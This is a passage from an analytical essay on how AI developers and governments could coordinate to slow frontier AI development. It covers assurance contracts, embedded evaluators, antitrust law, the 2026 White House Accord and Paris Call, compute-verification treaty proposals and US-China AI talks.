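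The bonus has to be large enough to cover any cost of signing a deal that fails. That cost might be substantial for an AI developer, since investors marked down assets linked to OpenAI and Anthropic after their chief executives merely called for a slower pace. But a bonus above 1.25 points would be too large, because four signers could then profit by paying the fifth to refuse.

If the contract needs only four signatures, each developer would rather be the one left out, because the outsider gets 4 while the four signers get 2.5 each. Suppose the developers decide at the same time and cannot agree on who stays out. If each signs with the same probability, the only stable probability above zero is two-thirds, and the contract then takes effect 46 percent of the time. A threshold of three would be useless, since three signers would get 2 each, the same as if everyone raced.

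This suggests the contract should require signatures from every developer whose racing would seriously harm the others, and ignore those too small to matter. But any of the required developers can then block the deal. If each has a 10 percent chance of refusing whatever the terms, a contract that needs five signatures will fail 41 percent of the time. Promising to go ahead with four if the fifth refuses would not help, because each developer would then have a reason to refuse first. A threshold of four works better if the outsider loses more than 1 point by staying out, for instance because governments buy AI only from companies that have signed.

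### What the signers need to see

An assurance contract makes signing safe, but it doesn't ensure that anyone complies. Once all five developers are bound, one that secretly races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Its rivals can threaten to start racing again, as in the repeated games described earlier, but they have to detect the violation before they can respond.

Anyone checking such an agreement would need to know whether a developer was training a larger model and whether it was using an unreleased model to build the next one. Outsiders can't see either of these. The agreement also needs precise wording, because an inspector can check a promise not to start a training run above a certain size before March, but not a promise to be more careful. Irving's doubt that companies will act on ambiguous evidence applies to any contract with vague terms.

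Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett tried to specify the conditions in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), written when frontier developers had only begun testing their models for dangerous abilities. Under their scheme, a developer whose model failed such a test would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would resume only after studying the danger and putting adequate precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett described four versions:

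- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause.
- Developers hire the same auditor, and all pause if any of their models fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and pause.

They thought the scheme was promising but saw competition law as a major obstacle. The scheme also misses danger in models nobody has tested, so a developer could avoid triggering a pause by testing late or badly.

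In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies. According to ABC News, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to pace AI development, and compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks.

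Karpf replies that bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and that heavy fines back them up. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such power. He also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much would eventually apply for one. If they earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

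A contract between developers could deal with part of this objection. It could require them to pay evaluators from a common fund, bar evaluators for some years from joining a company they had inspected, and release the other signers if a company withdrew access. A company could still remove its evaluators, but its rivals would find out. The contract would be weaker than a law because the only punishment would be a return to racing.

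### The first two steps of Amodei's plan

Embedded evaluators were the first of three steps in the September plan. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier developers. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The third step concerned agreements with authoritarian governments.

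ABC News reports that Altman, too, promised to adopt evaluators, and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI then called for international technical standards led by the United States on 21 September.

Companies have made more visible progress on giving evaluators access than on agreeing to common limits. METR and Redwood Research have reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, but a single review falls short of permanent access, and in November Amodei was still asking for a law to require evaluators. Neither OpenAI's second pause nor Anthropic's delay placed any limits on a rival.

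### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Executives who join a cartel can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times what they lost.

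Developers who agreed to delay releasing better models would limit what customers could buy, and a good motive might not protect them from antitrust liability. The argument for pacing is uncomfortably close to one the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court said the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful.

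The law also covers agreements about technology. In 1969, the US government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after they and Daimler agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements held back a technology that reduced harm, whereas pacing is meant to reduce harm, but in each case rivals agree not to improve a product as fast as they could.

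Even offering a conditional promise may be risky. In 2004, the head of Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts, told investors that it would stop undercutting its only major rival if the rival responded in kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused Valassis of inviting the rival to collude, and the company settled. A chief executive who says his company will slow down if three named rivals do is making a similar offer, though about safety instead of prices.

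A lawsuit came nine days after Amodei published his essay. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that it accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. Each company is free to slow down by itself, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to do so. The public replies, from which each chief executive learned where the others stood, may help the plaintiffs show this.

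### Safer cooperation and possible exemptions

Not all cooperation on safety carries the same risk:

| What developers do together | Legal position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks, flaws and incidents | Usually safe if they keep prices and business plans out of it |
| Develop common tests and safety standards | Usually lawful if the process is open, but riskier if the standard shuts out rivals |
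| Ask the government for a law | Generally protected, even if the law would reduce competition |
| Agree on release dates, training limits or a pause | Risky, because the agreement directly limits what they offer |

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing antitrust law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

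Two US laws provide partial exemptions from antitrust law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint research venture are liable for actual rather than triple damages, and courts must use the rule of reason. That suits shared safety research better than a shared slowdown. The Defense Production Act goes further, giving companies a defence against competition claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervises. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The Act might also cover an agreement to slow AI development, but only if the President wanted it to.

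Mills describes a July 2026 bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would let AI developers share information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. An exemption for sharing threat information would not make it legal for developers to agree on a slower pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the developers asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

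US antitrust authorities have not encouraged cooperation between AI companies. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, leaving companies with less official advice. In January 2025, FTC staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could give the larger partner sensitive information and make it harder to switch suppliers. In September 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, but the administration's "moat-digging" remark expressed a similar suspicion.

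Independent experts were also mostly against an exemption, though less hostile to cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them in November, and the most common answer was that companies need guidance instead. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Developers could submit an assurance contract for review before signing it. But a favourable letter would not stop customers from suing, and one expert doubted that today's agencies would handle the matter well.

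### The White House Accord

The agreements that companies have signed so far avoid most of these legal problems because they do not limit the pace of development. On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes its four main recommendations:

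1. Companies keep internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, check alignment and block cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team manages those controls.
3. An external auditor verifies that they work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the team and reviews the auditor's reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Deutscher notes that they had already adopted several of the practices, so signing required little of them. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the six signatories.

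Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. An external auditor could still be useful to an assurance contract, but only if rivals could read the results. Another limitation is that the companies choose their own auditors.

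### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. It deals with more of what rivals would need to know about one another, but much of the wording is loose. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
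- support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use;
- comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize.

Under the clause on evaluation, evaluations should also be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that lets evaluators see very little could claim to be complying already. On serious incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information and agree to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The promise of a shutdown mechanism is firmer, but it doesn't commit a company to stop a model when a rival does.

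According to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord, so neither document covers all the leading American developers.

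The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement. It sets no common limits on risk and no penalties. Its promise to follow national standards is legally binding only where a country has already made those standards law. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to the Frontier Safety Commitments, which companies including Google, Meta and xAI made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Those commitments went further on paper, because the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the promise.

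### Protecting the public or protecting incumbents

Ferguson suspected that companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they think safety talks can go ahead with the right structure. One of the Chamber's experts also warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that reduce competition.

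A voluntary slowdown alone would be a poor way to keep rivals out. In the five-developer example, the outsider does best because it can race while the others hold back. Incumbents benefit more if they slow down together and also persuade the government to impose costly rules on everyone else, the combination that worried Ferguson.

Companies can profit from a slowdown at their customers' expense. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion a year on racing, mainly to take customers from one another. If they agree to stop, each saves $10 billion and customers wait longer for better AI. The companies' profits would rise even if AI were perfectly safe, so their support for an agreement does not show that it protects anyone else.

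The agreement's terms are better evidence. An agreement would be easier to defend if it covered only dangerous capabilities, was open to any developer, expired on a fixed date, and let outside evaluators decide when work could resume. The companies would also have to keep prices, customers and product plans out of their discussions. By this standard, the White House Accord deserves more suspicion than the Paris Call, because six of the largest technology companies will meet to write standards that smaller developers may have to follow. The Paris Call's signatories include smaller developers such as Cohere and Mistral.

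Leaving smaller developers free to race protects competition, but it also limits how long the agreement can last. If the signers are six months ahead and slow to half speed while an outsider continues at full speed, the outsider will catch up within a year. It would then have to join, or the signers would have little reason to continue. A newcomer will be more willing to join if it can help revise the limits instead of accepting those its larger rivals wrote.

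## Agreements between states

Nobody can force a government to slow down the way a government can force its own companies to. A government can refuse to sign a treaty and can usually leave one by giving notice. The economist Scott Barrett therefore argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that countries join and comply because it is in their interest.

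That is hard to arrange. Barrett showed in 1994, in a model of identical countries, that a self-enforcing treaty attracts many members only when it achieves little more than the countries would have achieved without it. Outsiders benefit from other countries' restraint without having to restrain themselves, much as the three firms outside the coalition in the seven-firm model earned more than the four inside it. Two agreements have dealt with this by changing what a country gets if it stays out.

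### Trade limits and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later stopped importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries.

Suppose ten countries would all be better off with a treaty, but each loses 3 more by joining than it gains from its own restraint. Each country then stays out whatever the others do. Now suppose members refuse to trade with non-members, and every country loses 1 for each country it cannot trade with. If three others have joined, a country loses 9 by joining (3 from the treaty and 6 from lost trade) but only 3 by staying out. If eight others have joined, it loses 4 by joining and 8 by staying out. Joining is better once at least seven others have joined,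 so the trade limits turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

The remaining risk is that a country joins before enough others do. The protocol reduced this risk by taking effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

Several things besides the trade limits helped the treaty succeed. American officials estimated in 1988 that it would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut CFCs on its own, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, so it had reason to act whatever other countries did. Few companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market and said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation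 created demand for them. China and India held out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to a fund that would pay poorer members' costs.

Air measurements can also reveal cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted.

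AI has few of these advantages. No company can offer a harmless substitute for a more capable model, and a secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere. The strongest parallel is the small number of producers, because only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips.

### A tax that other countries can collect

In the earlier example of tax competition, two countries kept cutting their rates to attract each other's companies. The global minimum corporate tax removes most of the reward for cutting rates. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent wherever they operate.

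Suppose a company earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. It pays $50 million there, and its home country can collect another $100 million to bring the total to 15 percent. If the home country has not adopted the rule, other members where the company operates can collect the $100 million instead. The low-tax country gains little by undercutting the rest, since the company pays $150 million anyway. If it raised its own rate to 15 percent, it would collect the full $150 million itself.

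The European Union, Britain, Japan and others began applying the rules in 2024. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the rules against American companies. That June, the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of 147 countries adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026.

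From 2026, other countries therefore cannot collect the minimum tax that an American multinational leaves unpaid elsewhere. They can still charge it 15 percent on profits earned within their own borders. The United States argues that its own minimum taxes serve a similar purpose, and the group plans to review the arrangement by 2029. The tax shows that an agreement can make undercutting pointless for most countries, but also that a large enough country can use threats to win an exemption. An AI treaty would also need the consent of the United States.

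### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Fear of a shared disaster might hold an agreement together without trade limits or taxes. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* with groups of ten students. Each student could give the group up to 20 chips, ten at a cost of 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip given paid 5 cents to each of the ten members, but if the group gave too few, every member lost €15. Students could propose a target and pledge an amount beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

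Some groups knew that the danger point was 150 chips, or 15 per member, and most of them avoided the loss. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, and most of them gave so little that the loss was certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference.

The payoffs explain why. If the danger point was 150 chips and the other nine students gave 135, the tenth could prevent a €15 loss by giving 15 chips, which cost €6. This was an assurance game, because each student wanted to give if the others did. When the danger point was uncertain, each chip after the hundredth reduced the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the student who gave it, who also got 5 cents back. Uncertainty therefore turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, because an expensive chip cost the student €1 but was worth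 €2 to the group.

With these payoffs, the student would gain from giving an expensive chip only if the range of possible danger points shrank from 100 chips to about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in a second experiment in 2014 and found that behaviour changed sharply at a dividing line. Better science therefore helps only if it locates the danger quite precisely.

This is discouraging for agreements on slow AI harms. Nobody knows how much human skill or oversight a country can lose before it cannot recover, and there may be no such point. Unlike students in a laboratory, governments can negotiate for years and punish one another. But the students agreed on what was at stake and would all have lost the same amount, and neither is true of governments facing AI. An agreement to limit AI-driven erosion would probably need its own penalties instead of relying on fear of the harm.

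### What inspectors could check

*Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising areas for checking what developers do. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Governments can track new chips from the factory and find large data centres by their electricity use.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty built on this idea. It would monitor training runs that use at least 10²² arithmetic operations and ban those that reach 10²⁴. Countries would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban, so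 a country could leave small groups of chips unmonitored without much risk.

Better training methods would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would take those 16 chips about nine days. Their treaty therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to check. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 people, few enough to interview. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and a handful of them with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention.

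Inspectors would also struggle to tell what a finished model is doing. A data centre where AI answers customers' questions can look much like one where AI designs its successor. Scher and colleagues thought this was manageable in August 2025, when models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation had been speeding up progress since roughly the summer of 2025. Checking training alone is therefore less useful than it was.

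Inspectors would need to visit in person for now, because owners might be able to get around remote monitoring built into chips. Weapons are even harder to check, because a government might let a foreign inspector into a commercial data centre but not near its drones. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas.

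### Two plans for an agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes how the plan would work.

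| | Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Training above 10²⁴ operations, large groups of chips outside declared sites, and some research | Frontier development, with each government regulating its own companies |
| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors, a joint technical body, and each country's intelligence services | Each country checks what the others are doing |
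| What happens to violators | Sanctions first, then sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes as a last resort | If the deal breaks down, rivals destroy the computing power built since it began |
| Other countries | Get no AI chips unless they join | Eventually, all countries with major AI programmes or part of the chip supply chain join |

A weakness of the first plan is that either the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own sites or a ruling that it had cheated, because the governing council starts with only those two members and needs both to agree. The other country could still act on its own evidence, since the treaty lets any member take "protective actions". Enforcement between the two would therefore depend on sanctions and, in the end, the threat of force, much as it would without a treaty.

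Plan A proposes ways to make force less dangerous. Each side would hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or both would build them in third countries, with the United States building in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's computing power without attacking its territory. In the repeated game described earlier, retaliation failed if a cheater could keep its lead. Destroying the data centres would take away much of that lead, so the threat could deter cheating. The cheater would still keep what it had learned, though, and each side would have to trust the other not to use the switch without cause.

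The cost of checking is small by comparison. *Plan A* estimates that verification would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for one that costs $10 billion. It also estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, even a well-organized secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues cite, better methods could make up that difference in about three years, but the project would have to develop them in secret.

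Monitoring also achieves nothing if nobody acts on what it finds. Plan A describes some hypothetical failures in which the alarms work, but regulators defer to the companies or a leader races ahead and dares the others to respond.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, names both plans as examples of the international deal he wants, so they are not really rivals. If China kept racing anyway, his group would also want the United States to look for ways to slow it down.

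### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are far from adopting either plan, but they are talking. A meeting in Geneva in 2024 stalled, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to try again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

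During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

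Few details of the incident channel are public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel could still stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either side builds.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts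 to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Even if both sides understood the agreement the same way, neither has said how it would check compliance, and the terms Bessent described would allow a human to approve a list of targets in a few seconds.

A hotline can come before a larger agreement. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the first treaty limiting nuclear tests. But they had already been negotiating over tests for years, and other countries could detect most of the explosions that the treaty banned. Scher and colleagues would also start with transparency and confidence-building and then move to limits. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical advice on shared risks and to exclude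 export controls.

### Whether either side would comply

One reason to expect cheating is that both governments still want to win. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American labs to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new controls could strain relations. China might see a treaty signed under these conditions as a way to keep it in second place.

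Neither country could assume that the other would keep an agreement it had signed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and one on medium-range missiles in 2019, the latter after accusing Russia of cheating. A Chinese negotiator could also point to the American exemption from the minimum tax.

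Denying chips to outsiders might persuade most countries to join, since few could build their own supply. It would put less pressure on China. The Montreal Protocol threatened outsiders with the loss of trade they already had, but China already cannot buy the best American chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200s it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own industry. A better incentive for China might be access, under inspection, to chips it cannot buy now.

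Each side may also have selfish reasons to comply. An AI system that escapes human control could harm the country that built it, and the Chinese Communist Party has no obvious interest in creating something it cannot command. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss global rules and standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Experts cited in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology.

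Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under their proposed halt, which makes the treaty more attractive to China. They argue that the alternative is also poor for the United States, because pausing alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They estimate that even a joint pause would last only a couple of years unless other countries joined.

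These reasons matter only if leaders believe the danger is serious, as in the earlier model of two evenly matched states. Xi and Wang gave up nothing by making their statements, and Trump has called such fears a hoax. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. A government that opened one large data centre to the other side's inspectors would give better evidence of its intentions than any statement so far.

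### Agreements about work

Almost all of this concerns frontier development. Scher and colleagues list mass unemployment among the dangers that a halt would reduce, because it would stop AI from becoming able to do more jobs. But their treaty would let companies keep using existing models, which can already replace many people. Inspectors could not detect that kind of automation by counting chips.

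A treaty on workplace automation could borrow from the minimum tax. In the earlier example, a tax of 0.30 per automated task raised the cost of using AI at home to 0.60, while a foreign supplier offered the same service for 0.40. Suppose countries agreed that an importer's government could collect the 0.30 whenever the supplier's government had not. The foreign service would then cost 0.70, and the supplier's government would do better to collect the tax itself. The European Union has applied a similar charge since January 2026 to carbon-heavy imports such as steel and cement, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. But it is much easier to measure a steel plant's emissions than to tell whether a person or an AI system wrote a report.

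The existing minimum tax could help governments pay to support people who lose their jobs, though it would not slow automation. The American exemption weakens the tax for this purpose too, because many of the largest AI businesses have American parent companies.

Trade agreements are another possibility, because some already regulate how companies treat workers abroad. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a car is exempt from tariffs only if about 40 percent of its value comes from plants that pay an average of at least $16 an hour. A future agreement could require exporters to give workers notice before automating their jobs, or to pay for retraining. These duties are easier to check than the number of tasks AI does, but they would slow automation only a little.

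Governments tried to agree on working hours in 1919, when the first convention of the International Labour Organization limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week, an international version of Mill's law. Some governments, including those of France and Italy, ratified it on condition that certain rivals did so too, and Britain never ratified it. The French government wanted protection from foreign competition, but it had already passed its own eight-hour law in 1919 without waiting for the others.
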